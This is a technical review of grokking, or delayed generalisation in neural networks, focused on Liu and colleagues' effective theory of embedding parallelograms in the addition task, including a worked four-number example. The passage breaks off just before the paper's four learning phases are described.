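# Effective theories of representation learning and the evidence for grokking beyond algorithmic data

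## What grokking is and how a delay is measured

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network answers its training examples almost perfectly, but for a long time it does no better than chance on new ones. Then, with no change to the data or the training procedure, it starts to answer the new ones correctly too. Researchers at OpenAI described and named the effect in 2022, using small tables of arithmetic. It attracted attention because people often stop training a network when its performance on unseen data stops improving, and at that point a network that would later grok looks like a failure.

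A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss, a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training set. One pass through that set is an epoch. The test set holds examples that aren't used to change the weights. Many papers on grokking call it the validation set. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's top-scoring answer is right. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Training uses the loss to change the weights, while accuracy is only measured along the way.

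### The 2022 experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks to complete the table of a binary operation, which takes two symbols and returns a third. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where the symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 96 and results wrap around. The 97 possible dividends and 96 possible divisors give 9,312 equations. A random half of these formed the training set, and the other half formed the test set.

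Each number enters the network as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The network stores a vector for each token, called its embedding, which starts out random and changes during training like any other weight. The network can learn about the numbers only from the equations in which they appear. The paper compares the task to a Sudoku. The network is a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings.

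Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. The network barely generalised until step 100,000, and test accuracy took nearly a million steps to match training accuracy. Other operations showed a similar delay, but only when the training set was close to the smallest size that let the network generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time.

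Networks trained on less data took much longer to generalise. Power and colleagues measured the median number of steps to 99% test accuracy for products of permutations of five objects. When the training set held around 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data increased the number of steps by 40 to 50%, so removing five points would multiply it by roughly five to eight. The time needed to fit the training set barely changed and, if anything, fell, so the delay grew almost entirely because generalising took longer. The networks did not generalise on every exact rule. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the table to train on.

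The other strong influence was weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights during training. If θ is the vector of all weights, η the learning rate (the size of a step) and γ the strength of the decay, one step of plain gradient descent with weight decay is

θ ← (1 − ηγ)θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The length of θ is the weight norm, written w. At the authors' usual settings, η = 0.001 and γ = 1, the decay term takes 0.1% off every weight at each step. On the permutation task, weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most of the other changes they tried, among them dropout and added noise. But it is not what creates the delay. For the million-step division run the authors switched weight decay off, precisely to show how late generalisation can begin.

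The weight norm also depends on the initial weights. Standard recipes draw these at random from a narrow range, and an experimenter can multiply them all by a factor α, the initialisation scale. A large α makes w large before the first training step. Power and colleagues did not vary α, but later attempts to produce grokking in other settings relied mainly on changing it.

### Putting a number on the delay

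*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) gives a working definition of grokking with a measurable delay. A run groks if training and test accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, and test accuracy does so at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy. Grokking is one of four learning phases into which the paper sorts every run.

The definition is clear and easy to apply, but it gives odd results in edge cases. It would classify the division run that made grokking famous as memorisation, because test accuracy in that run was still near chance at step 100,000. The fixed gap of 1,000 steps also does not account for the pace of training. Suppose one network fits its training data at step 50 and generalises at step 900, while another fits its data at step 50,000 and generalises at step 51,500. Only the second groks by the definition, even though its delay was 3%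 of the time it took to fit the data and the first network's delay was seventeen times its fitting time.

For this reason some papers use ratios. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, divides the test time by the training time. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit the same S-shaped curve to training and test accuracy, find the midpoint of each rise, and divide the gap between the midpoints by the training midpoint. Their fit also measures how steep the rise is. In both of their test settings, longer relative delays went with gentler rises, which does not fit well with the popular description of grokking as a long wait followed by a sudden leap.

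The accuracy threshold is also a free choice. If t_train(τ) and t_test(τ) are the first steps at which training and test accuracy reach a level τ, the delay is t_test(τ) − t_train(τ), which varies with τ. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) sets τ at 99% for both curves. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses 99% for training and 98% for validation. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) uses 80%, for a grammar test on which guessing scores 50%. The choice seems to matter little for training. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) measures when the network has fitted the training data in two ways, by 99% accuracy and by a loss below 0.01, and the results are within 20 steps of each other. The choice can matter more for test accuracy. If test accuracy jumps from 1% to 100%, any threshold gives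 much the same delay. If it rises slowly and levels off at 90%, as it may on photographs or text, a threshold of 80% gives a short delay, while one of 95% counts the network as never generalising.

Smaller conventions matter too. Accuracy can cross the threshold repeatedly when the learning rate is high, so *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) counts a crossing only if it holds for three evaluations in a row. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* leaves runs that never reach 99% out of its average delay and lists them separately; the average alone would make a setting in which half the runs fail look faster than it is. The cut-off between grokking and early generalisation may also be chosen from the data. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), runs with γ = 1 reached 99% test accuracy after 3,398 steps on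 average and runs with γ = 2 after about 1,528. The paper set its cut-off in the gap between the two groups after the results were known. This cut-off is reasonable for sorting those runs but has no meaning outside them.

### Accuracy against loss

A model can improve without its accuracy changing. In Zhao's example, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example, but some wrong answer remains slightly more likely, so accuracy stays at zero. Cross-entropy falls from 4.6 to 0.8 over the same period, so most of the learning has happened before accuracy starts to rise.

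It can also produce a delay out of very little. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied about the simplest learner there is, a linear function that has to match another linear function on random inputs. The outputs are plain numbers, so "accuracy" needs an invented tolerance: a prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below ε. In this model accuracy then depends on the loss L alone,

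accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L)),

where erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. When there are more training examples than input dimensions, both losses fall smoothly towards zero, but late in training the test loss is larger than the training loss by a factor of about 1/(1 − √λ)², with λ the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. At λ = 0.9 that factor is about 380. The training loss drops below the tolerance first, the test loss arrives much later, and the accuracy plot shows grokking. Nothing happens in the learner at the moment of the jump. Levi and colleagues conclude that here the jump is an artefact of how one defines accuracy. The lag between the losses is real enough; what the threshold adds is the look of a sudden discovery.

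*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) contains an even clearer case, again a regression task with an invented tolerance. The paper plots the same training run with several tolerances. Only some of the plots show grokking, while the training and test losses stay close together throughout.

This does not seem to overturn the original finding. The same paper plots both loss and accuracy for a network learning modular addition, where accuracy can be measured without choosing a tolerance because each answer is either right or wrong. Training accuracy becomes perfect at about epoch 2,000, when training loss is near 0.06. Test loss reaches that level between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, as test accuracy rises, so the delay appears in both measures. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the loss curve is if anything more striking than the accuracy curve, because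 test loss climbs from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it falls.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* therefore prefers to measure the delay in loss, and argues that a delay in loss implies one in accuracy but not the reverse. One counterexample is enough to show that the reverse does not hold. The claim that a delay in loss implies one in accuracy rests on examples, and I would not rely on it for image data, where a test loss that rises and later falls is also a sign of a different and older phenomenon.

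### Double descent and slow improvement

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deep Double Descent* that as networks grow, their performance on new data often gets worse and then better again, and that the same can happen during training. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) describes the training pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, as test error that first decreases, then increases, then decreases again. It often involves wrong labels in the training data. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports the pattern for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 20% of the labels corrupted. It appeared only in networks wide enough to fit the training data; in narrower ones, test error did not come down within 4,000 epochs.

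In double descent, a network generalises usefully early in training, loses some of that ability as it fits the remaining examples, and then recovers. Grokking lacks this early generalisation, because test accuracy is near chance from the start and improves only long after the network has fitted the training data.

Grokking and double descent are not cleanly separate. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, repeated the modular division experiment and plotted a single run in three ways. Accuracy shows grokking, the logarithm of accuracy shows a small double descent, and loss shows a larger one. They traced the early bump to the easy rule that zero divided by anything is zero, which settles one equation in 97. They propose that both phenomena come from patterns learned at different speeds: first a quick and useful heuristic, then memorisation, then a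 slow pattern that generalises well and eventually dominates. Adjusting how much the first and last of these can explain changes their model's output smoothly from one kind of curve to the other. But the model has so many free curves that it shows only that a common cause is possible. Their better evidence is that they correctly predicted grokking would occur on modular division as networks get larger, as double descent does.

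Test accuracy often keeps rising slowly near the end of a long run, and Zhao would not call this "grokking" when the rise is gradual and in step with training accuracy. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that the definition was never strict. In practice, researchers consider a run more grokking-like when the gap is long, when training performance is near perfect during the wait rather than stuck at a middling level, and when the rise is abrupt. Abruptness is the weakest of these criteria, because measuring with a threshold can easily make a gradual rise look abrupt. The same late rise in accuracy can also have several causes. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, treat fitting the data, learning the useful feature and reaching a target accuracy as three distinct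 events, and in their model a network can learn the feature and still not reach the target accuracy.

The first remaining question is whether we can predict from the training fraction, weight decay and starting weights when a network will generalise, or that it never will. The second is whether the delay occurs when no exact rule generates the data. Every table in the 2022 experiments follows a rule that makes a perfect test score possible, but photographs and sentences have no such rule. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) reported inducing grokking on images, language and molecules. Jeffares and van der Schaar replied that such cases depend on a greatly inflated initialisation scale, and that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

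## The effective theory of embeddings in the addition task

*Towards Understanding Grokking* gives a method for calculating whether a network will generalise, and after how many steps, from the part of the addition table it trains on. The method applies to adding whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 without wrap-around. Liu and colleagues model only the embeddings, and replace the rest of the network and the true loss with a simpler quantity that depends on the embeddings' positions. Physicists call such a simplification an effective theory, and *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) uses the term for several later approximations of the same kind.

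### A network that adds its embeddings

The toy model stores a vector E_k for each number k. To answer i + j it adds the two vectors and passes the result to a decoder, which is an ordinary multilayer network:

(i, j) → Dec(E_i + E_j).

The embeddings and the decoder both start random and are trained together. Each answer c has a target vector Y_c. In the regression version, the targets are fixed random vectors, so Y_5 and Y_7 can't be used to predict Y_6. In the classification version, the target is a list of zeros with a single 1. Because i + j and j + i count as the same example, the addition table has p(p + 1)/2 entries, or 55 when p = 10.

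Adding the embeddings gives the model a large head start, since the transformer of Power and colleagues had to learn how to combine two symbols. Liu and colleagues defend the choice with a known theorem that any function of two inputs that ignores their order has the form ρ(φ(x) + φ(y)). Multiplication of positive numbers, for example, is exp(ln x + ln y). A sum followed by a decoder can therefore represent any operation in which order doesn't matter, although the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find that representation. For operations in which order does matter, such as combining permutations, Liu and colleagues replace the vectors with matrices and the sum with a matrix product.

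### How equal sums carry an answer to an unseen pair

Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If the embeddings satisfy E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the decoder receives the same vector for both sums, so once it has learned to answer 14 for 6 + 8, it also answers 14 for 5 + 9. Liu and colleagues call the relation E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n a parallelogram. The four embeddings are its corners, with E_i opposite E_j. When measuring parallelograms, they allow a small error δ in the equality.

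Two propositions link parallelograms to the training data. Proposition 1 says that when the training loss is zero, a parallelogram can only join pairs with the same answer. If E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n, the decoder gives both pairs the same output. Zero loss makes the outputs Y_{i+j} and Y_{m+n}, and since different answers have different targets, i + j = m + n. The paper states this for any parallelogram, but zero training loss fixes the output only for training pairs, so the proof covers only parallelograms whose two pairs are both in the training set. The embeddings of an unseen pair can happen to have the same sum as those of a training pair with a different answer, and the network then gets the unseen pair wrong.

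Proposition 2 proves the reverse implication. It assumes zero training loss and an injective decoder, meaning one that never maps different inputs to the same output. If two training pairs have the same answer, zero loss makes their outputs equal, and injectivity then implies E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n.

Proposition 2 depends heavily on the assumption that the decoder is injective. A network that has memorised its training data also has zero loss, but its decoder sends several scattered sums to the same answer, which an injective decoder can't do. So Proposition 2 describes the embeddings of a network that has not memorised, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one. That explanation has to come from how the embeddings move during training.

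To measure how far a network has got, Liu and colleagues define the representation quality index (RQI). Let P₀ be the set of all equal-sum relations that hold in the full table, and P(R) the subset that the embeddings R satisfy within the error δ. Then

RQI = |P(R)| / |P₀|.

For p = 10 there are 70 such relations. Random embeddings satisfy practically none of them, so their RQI is 0. Evenly spaced points on a straight line, E_k = u + kv for some vectors u and v, satisfy all of them and have an RQI of 1. The paper also defines predicted accuracy as the fraction of pairs in the table that either are in the training set or have the same embedding sum as a training pair with the same answer.

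The RQI can be 1 even when predicted accuracy is low. For example, with p = 6, the training set could be the pairs (0,4), (1,3), (2,2), (1,5), (2,4) and (3,3). If the embeddings satisfy the relations among these pairs, all six numbers lie on an evenly spaced line and the RQI is 1. But the training set contains only the answers 4 and 6, and it already includes every pair that gives them, so the network can't answer any unseen pair. Liu and colleagues write that a unique line would result in perfect generalisation, but this also requires at least one training example of each answer. The sums 0, 1, 2p − 3 and 2p − 2 each come from just one pair, so no parallelogram can help with them.

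In other cases the RQI is too strict. Embeddings with many coordinates can form a perfect line in one coordinate and be arbitrary in the others. The RQI is then close to 0, but the network still generalises if its decoder ignores the arbitrary coordinates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and checked the predicted accuracy against real accuracy with one-dimensional embeddings.

Relations also imply other relations, so a modest training set can determine the whole line. With p = 6 again, 0 + 4 = 1 + 3 gives E_3 − E_0 = E_4 − E_1, and 1 + 5 = 2 + 4 gives E_4 − E_1 = E_5 − E_2. Together they give E_0 + E_5 = E_2 + E_3. If (0,5) is in the training set, the network can then answer 2 + 3. With matrices in place of vectors, it takes three relations to imply a fourth. The paper assumes that a network forms only the relations that its training data imply in this way. It calls this assumption the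 Alexander Principle and presents it as a belief, since a lucky initialization could break it.

### The effective loss

The central assumption of the theory is that any two training pairs with the same answer pull their sums together. Let D be the training set and P₀(D) the equal-sum relations in which both pairs belong to D. The average squared gap is

ℓ₀ = (1/|P₀(D)|) Σ |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²,

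where the sum runs over P₀(D). Shrinking all the embeddings by the same factor lowers ℓ₀ without improving their arrangement, and ℓ₀ is zero when they all sit at the origin, where every relation holds trivially. Liu and colleagues therefore divide by the total squared length of the embeddings, Z₀ = Σ|E_k|², and let the embeddings follow the gradient of the result:

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀ / Z₀,  dE_k/dt = −∂ℓ_eff/∂E_k.

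They apply this to embeddings normalised by subtracting the mean and rescaling by the spread. Time is continuous here, and one training step with learning rate η corresponds to a time η.

Multiplying all embeddings by the same factor leaves ℓ_eff unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component in the direction of overall growth or shrinkage, so Z₀ stays constant and the embeddings cannot collapse to zero. Putting all the numbers at the same nonzero point would also satisfy every relation trivially, but the paper's other conserved quantity, C = ΣE_k, rules this out. Normalised embeddings have C = 0, and if C stays at 0, embeddings that all coincide must be zero, which is impossible when Z₀ is constant.

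The paper claims that C is conserved from any starting value, but its proof omits a term that arises because shifting all embeddings together also changes Z₀. Including this term gives dC/dt = (2ℓ₀/Z₀²)C. While any relation is still violated, C is constant only if it starts at zero. Normalised embeddings start with C = 0, so the conclusion still holds.

### How long the line takes to form

Every coordinate of the embeddings obeys the same equations, so it is enough to follow one. Let R = (E_0, …, E_{p−1}) be the list of the p values of that coordinate. Since ℓ₀ is quadratic in R, its gradient is linear, and the dynamics become

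dR/dt = −HR,  with H_ij = (1/Z₀) ∂²ℓ₀/∂E_i∂E_j.

This equation leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from the Z₀ in the denominator. That part multiplies all the embeddings by a common factor that keeps Z₀ constant. The simplified equation therefore gives the exact shape of the arrangement but the wrong overall size.

The matrix H has p eigenvectors v_1, …, v_p. Each is a pattern of displacements that keeps its form while it shrinks, at a rate given by its eigenvalue. If the starting embeddings are R(0) = Σ a_i v_i, then

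R(t) = Σ a_i v_i e^(−λ_i t),

with the eigenvalues ordered from the smallest up. Two of them are zero for every training set. Adding the same constant to all embeddings changes E_i + E_j and E_m + E_n equally, so the pattern (1, 1, …, 1) violates no relation. The pattern (0, 1, …, p − 1) violates none either, because i + j = m + n in every relation. Combinations of these two patterns are exactly the evenly spaced lines u + kv. In other words, the two eigenvalues vanish because they belong to the arrangement the network is supposed to reach, and the effective loss has no reason to change it.

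If the third eigenvalue λ₃ is positive, every other pattern dies away and the line is left. The slowest pattern takes a time 1/λ₃ to shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7, which is

1/(λ₃η)

training steps. After three such periods about 5% of it remains. Liu and colleagues call λ₃ the grokking rate.

If λ₃ is zero, at least one more pattern violates no relation in the training set. The effective loss can reach zero with any amount of that pattern present, so the amount set by the random initialisation stays the same however long training continues. This is how the theory explains networks that never generalise. More precisely, such a network never reaches the complete line, but it may still answer some unseen sums. In the example above, the training pairs (0,4), (1,3), (1,5), (2,4) and (0,5) leave λ₃ at zero, yet the network can answer 2 + 3.

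The constant in the formula for the time is not very reliable. Liu and colleagues give the time as 1/(λ₃η) in the text of the published paper, but label a plot in the same version with 1/(2λ₃η). The rate also contains 1/Z₀, so it depends on the scale to which one normalises the embeddings. These problems don't affect predictions about how the time changes from one training set to another.

### The case of four numbers

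With p = 4 one can carry out the whole calculation by hand. The table has ten pairs, and only the sums 2, 3 and 4 arise in more than one way:

0 + 2 = 1 + 1,  0 + 3 = 1 + 2,  1 + 3 = 2 + 2.

Suppose the training set contains the six pairs in these relations. Acting on (E_0, E_1, E_2, E_3), the relations have the coefficients (1, −2, 1, 0), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (0, 1, −2, 1). Multiplying each list by itself to form a matrix, adding the three matrices and setting Z₀ = 1 gives

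H = (2/3) ×
[ 2 −3 0 1 ]
[ −3 6 −3 0 ]
[ 0 −3 6 −3 ]
[ 1 0 −3 2 ].

The patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 3) have eigenvalue 0, as they must. The pattern (1, −1, −1, 1), a bow in which the outer two numbers shift one way and the inner two the other, has eigenvalue 4. The remaining pattern, the S-shape (1, −3, 3, −1), has eigenvalue 20/3, so λ₃ = 4. At a learning rate of η = 0.001, the bow shrinks by a factor of e every 250 steps and the S-shape every 150.

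Taking pairs out of the training set changes λ₃ as follows.

| Pairs taken out of the six | Relations left | λ₃ | Steps, 1/(λ₃η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 | 250 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 5 − √5 ≈ 2.76 | 362 |
| (0,3) | 2 | 2 | 500 |
| (1,1) and (2,2) | 1 | 0 | never |

Without (1,1), the effective loss no longer includes the relation 0 + 2 = 1 + 1. The other two relations still imply it, because subtracting 1 + 3 = 2 + 2 from 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 gives E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1. The line therefore still forms, and the network answers 1 + 1 correctly because its embeddings have the same sum as those of 0 + 2. But the line forms more slowly. The total pull has hardly changed, since ℓ₀ is an average over the remaining relations, but it is more uneven. The faster pattern now takes 138 steps to shrink by a factor of e, and the slower one takes 362 instead of 250.

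Removing (0,3) leaves just as many examples, but the time rises to 500 steps. The lost relation, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, is the one a bow violates most, so the bow shrinks more slowly. λ₃ therefore depends on which examples are in the training set as well as how many. Liu and colleagues find that above the critical size, λ₃ rises on average with the amount of data, which agrees with Power and colleagues' finding that networks generalize sooner with more data.

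With both (1,1) and (2,2) left out of the training set, the only remaining condition is 0 + 3 = 1 + 2. Embedding the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 1, 5 and 6 satisfies it, since 0 + 6 = 1 + 5. The decoder can fit all four training pairs by answering 2 at the point 5, 3 at 6 and 4 at 7. But the unseen sums 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 fall at 2 and 10, where the decoder has had no training. The effective loss is already zero, so nothing moves the embeddings towards even spacing.

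All the step counts are for Z₀ = 1. Normalising the four embeddings to unit variance instead makes Z₀ = 4 and each count four times as large, but does not change the ratios between the rows.

### Where the critical training size comes from

In this theory, the critical training size is the amount of data at which λ₃ becomes nonzero. The training set must supply p − 2 independent relations, which leave the p unknown positions with only the two degrees of freedom of a line. For p = 10, Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability that the training set determines a unique line rises sharply at around 40% of the table, or 22 of the 55 pairs.

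A simple count gives nearly the same number. If n training examples share an answer, they supply at most n − 1 independent relations. Summed over all answers, the number of independent relations is at most the number of training pairs minus the number of different answers. Twenty-two random pairs have 13.7 different answers on average, so they supply at most 8.3 independent relations on average, and placing ten numbers on a line requires 8. The threshold is therefore roughly where the training set first has enough relations. Some sets of 22 pairs still fail because some of their relations follow from others.

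By the same count, the threshold for larger tables is about 2.2p examples. The table has about p²/2 entries, so the critical share falls as roughly 4.4/p. The 40% figure applies to p = 10. For ordinary addition with p = 97, the predicted share is about 4.5%, and the true requirement is somewhat higher because a random set that small is likely to miss a number altogether. Liu and colleagues read their 40% as agreeing with Power and colleagues' findings, but the tables in those experiments had about a hundred symbols and followed other rules, so the similar percentages are weak evidence for the theory. Varying p to see whether the critical share falls would be a better test.

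Enough training data to form a line can also be too little for high accuracy. With 22 random training pairs at p = 10, a network with a perfect line could answer only about two-thirds of the unseen sums on average, because the answers to the rest never occur in the training set. Many such runs would count as memorisation even with a perfect representation, since the working definition of grokking requires 90% test accuracy.

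Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, derived a critical training set size from information instead of geometry. In their tasks, a network predicts whether a given relation holds between two of 30 elements, for example whether two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 3. The full table has 900 entries. Specifying the remainder of each element takes about 30 × log₂3 ≈ 48 bits, and a yes-or-no example supplies at most one bit, so at least 48 examples, about 5% of the table, are necessary. More are needed because the information in different examples overlaps. Baek and colleagues model this as balls thrown at random into 48 boxes, where filling 90% of the boxes takes about 108 balls, or 12% of the table. The network needs still more data to learn what kind of relation it is, an extra amount they call the inductive gap. The estimate does not depend on embeddings, but it also implies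 a critical share that falls as the table grows.

*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) argues that a network whose internal features stay almost fixed must train on a constant fraction of the table to generalise on addition modulo p, however large the table is. The paper also reports that transformers trained on 2p^(5/3) examples, a share of the table that shrinks as p grows, generalised after their features had begun to change. The effective theory assumes such change, since its embeddings always move.

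### Deriving the loss from a slow decoder

Liu and colleagues support the effective loss with a derivation from the true squared-error loss, for a decoder that is linear: D(x) = Ax + b, with a matrix A and a vector b. Take two training pairs with the same target y, and write x₁ = E_i + E_j and x₂ = E_m + E_n for their sums. The derivation treats x₁ and x₂ as points that can move freely. If the embeddings have the learning rate η_E, gradient descent on ½|Ax + b − y|² moves the first point according to

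dx₁/dt = −η_E Aᵀ(Ax₁ + b − y),

and the second point follows the same equation with x₂. Subtracting one from the other removes b and y:

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −η_E AᵀA(x₁ − x₂).

The two sums attract each other with a force proportional to their distance, like the ends of a spring. If the decoder learns so slowly that A keeps its starting value, standard starting weights keep AᵀA close to the identity matrix, and the energy of the spring is ½|x₁ − x₂|². Averaging over all pairs of training examples with the same answer gives ℓ₀, apart from a factor of ½ and the division by Z₀. Liu and colleagues add that division to make the loss independent of scale; it does not follow from this argument.

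The attraction between sums with the same answer is well supported, because b and y cancel exactly. The paper's argument for ignoring the other force on the embeddings is weaker. That force, η_E Aᵀ(y − b), pushes each sum towards a place where the decoder's output matches the target. The paper calls it an external force and argues that it fades as b approaches y. But b learns at the same rate as A, so in the limit of a slow decoder b stays where it started and the force doesn't fade. Even if b learned quickly, it could match only one of the addition task's 2p − 1 targets at a time. The force is the same for two sums with the same answer, so it doesn't affect their attraction, but it differs between answers, and the effective loss omits it.

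Freezing A also removes the effect of weight decay, which the paper's derivation includes as a penalty on the size of A that would gradually weaken the spring. λ₃ therefore depends on the training pairs and not on the weight-decay strength γ, although γ had a strong influence in the experiments of Power and colleagues. The theory also leaves out the time the decoder needs to fit the training data. It predicts when the representation forms, which gives the time of generalisation, but calculating the delay between fitting and generalisation requires a fitting time from another source.

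How slow does the decoder have to be? Baek and colleagues answered this for two points with the same target by letting A change as well. In one dimension, let a be the slope of the decoder, r half the distance between the points, and η_A the decoder's learning rate. Then

da/dt = −2η_A a r²,  dr/dt = −η_E a² r,

and the quantity a²/(2η_A) − r²/η_E stays constant throughout training. If it is positive at the start, r falls to zero while the decoder still has some slope, so the points merge. If it is negative, the slope reaches zero first. The points then stay apart, and the decoder gives them the same output by being flat between them, which is memorisation. Merging therefore requires η_E a₀² > 2η_A r₀², where a₀ and r₀ are the starting values. Faster embeddings, a steeper initial decoder and points that start closer together all help.

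van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, analysed a similar pair of points with a smooth encoder network in place of the table of embeddings. For two inputs with the same target, their formula for the final distance leads to a condition of the same form. When the starting weights are small, the squared distance ends up proportional to the distance between the inputs times the distance between their targets. Inputs with different targets therefore stay apart, so a theory of this type can include the separation that the effective loss lacks.

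### Different answers and wrap-around sums

The effective loss pulls equal answers together but does nothing to keep different answers apart. In the earlier p = 4 example with (1,1) and (2,2) missing, the embeddings 0, 0, 1 and 1, or the same values shifted to have zero mean, satisfy the one remaining relation, so ℓ_eff is zero. But all four training pairs then have the same sum, and no decoder can recover the answers 2, 3 and 4 from that one sum. The effective loss therefore has minima that the true loss does not. This doesn't matter when λ₃ is positive, because a line already separates all the answers. Below the critical size, however, the theory predicts poorly where the embeddings end up.

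Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, added the missing repulsion. He studied the same kind of network on addition modulo 17, with two-dimensional embeddings. In his model, sums with the same answer attract each other with constant strength, and sums with different answers repel each other with a force inversely proportional to their distance. Because some of the trained networks arranged their embeddings in a circle, he also had to add a force that depends on a sum's direction from the origin.

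Modular addition, the standard task in grokking research, is a problem for the parallelogram theory. Because addition wraps around, the relations make every step E_{k+1} − E_k equal, and p steps lead back to the starting embedding. The steps therefore add up to zero, so each step is zero and all the embeddings coincide. If p is prime and the full table is in the training set, symmetry makes all the eigenvalues of H equal except the one for a common shift. After rescaling, the effective loss then leaves the embeddings in their initial arrangement.

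If the numbers instead sit at equal angles on a circle around the origin, the direction of E_i + E_j depends on i + j and its length depends on i − j. Sums with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the origin, at different distances and sometimes on opposite sides. Because these sums are not equal, there are hardly any parallelograms, but a decoder that uses only direction can still answer correctly. Liu and colleagues mention this limitation and suggest measuring distance by what the decoder distinguishes instead of by ordinary length. The theory would then depend on the decoder, which it was designed to leave out.

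Even for ordinary addition, the springs may not be the only source of order. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) derives how the embeddings move under the true cross-entropy loss, for a network that adds its embeddings and applies a simple decoder. When the starting weights are small, the main force early in training pulls each number's embedding towards the average output vector for the answers to that number's sums. In a full addition table of N numbers, two numbers that differ by k share N − k of their N answers, so the embeddings of neighbouring numbers move in similar directions. Yao and colleagues found the embeddings in numerical order after 100 epochs of training on addition. In modular addition, every number leads to every answer equally often, and the early embeddings all pointed in almost the same direction.

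This early force neither needs parallelograms nor produces them. If the output vectors are random, the squared distance between the embeddings of two numbers that differ by k grows in proportion to k, whereas on a straight line it would grow as k². The embeddings then follow an ordered curve, and sums of embeddings that should be equal are not. A plot of embeddings in the right order therefore fits both accounts. Even spacing would favour the springs, as would a formation time that tracks λ₃ when the set of missing pairs changes.

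## Tests of the effective theory in trained networks

Liu and colleagues compared their theory with trained networks mainly on ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, a table of 55 pairs. The networks had the same structure as the toy model, and each embedding was usually a single number, so the representation was ten points on a line.

### Predictions for the addition of ten numbers

The theory puts the critical training size near 40% of the table. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the table, using several random seeds, and recorded how many steps each took to reach an RQI above 0.95. The median number of steps also changes abruptly near 40%. This is the theory's clearest quantitative success, because the predicted threshold contains no adjustable constants.

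The threshold supports only part of the theory, though. It depends only on which relations the training pairs imply, so any training process that ended with embeddings satisfying all of those relations would have the same threshold. The result is good evidence that these networks generalise through equal sums, but evidence for the effective loss has to come from timing.

The theory agrees with trained networks only qualitatively on timing. The predicted formation time falls on average as the training set grows. The number of steps trained networks take to reach an RQI of 0.95 also falls, but the values differ from the predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the effective loss and the true one. They call these step counts "grokking steps", but they measured how long the embeddings take to form a line, so a network that fitted its training data and generalised at the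 same time could produce the same curve.

They also plotted the paths of the ten embeddings during training next to the paths the theory predicts. Both sets of points settle into a line after about three characteristic times, or 3/(λ₃η) steps, which is roughly when the line should look complete. The paths match only in their general shape. They suggest that the paths differ because the theory leaves out the decoder, in effect treating it as infinitely slow.

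Predicted accuracy agrees closely with measured accuracy when the embeddings are one-dimensional. Liu and colleagues calculated the predicted accuracy from the embeddings of networks they had already trained, so it isn't a forecast. The comparison tests whether equal sums of embeddings account for the answers a network gets right. Both accuracies cover the full table, including the training pairs. When the training set contains 80% of the table, a network that has only memorised those pairs scores at least 80% on both measures, so only accuracy above 80% is informative.

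If a network forms only the relations that its training data imply, those data set an upper limit on the RQI. The trained networks stayed within this limit but often fell well short of it, even with settings chosen to help. Liu and colleagues examined this shortfall with p = 4 and the six training pairs from the worked example above, for which the theory predicts a complete line. Some networks formed the line, while others formed arrangements that satisfied only some of the relations. Learning rates of 0.01 for the embeddings and 0.001 for the decoder gave better arrangements than the reverse. A positive λ₃ therefore makes the line possible but does not guarantee it, and the outcome depends partly on the decoder, which the theory omits.

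Liu and colleagues acknowledge that building addition into the network and using a simple dataset appear to limit how widely the results apply. They also don't expect the match between predicted and measured accuracy to carry over easily from one-dimensional embeddings to higher-dimensional ones, for which the RQI is too strict.

### The four learning phases

To study the decoder's influence, Liu and colleagues varied its learning rate and weight decay while training on 45 of the 55 pairs. That is about 82% of the table, well above the critical size, so a shortage of data can't explain the runs that failed. The other ten pairs formed the validation set, on which the 90% threshold allows at most one mistake. They sorted the runs into four phases:

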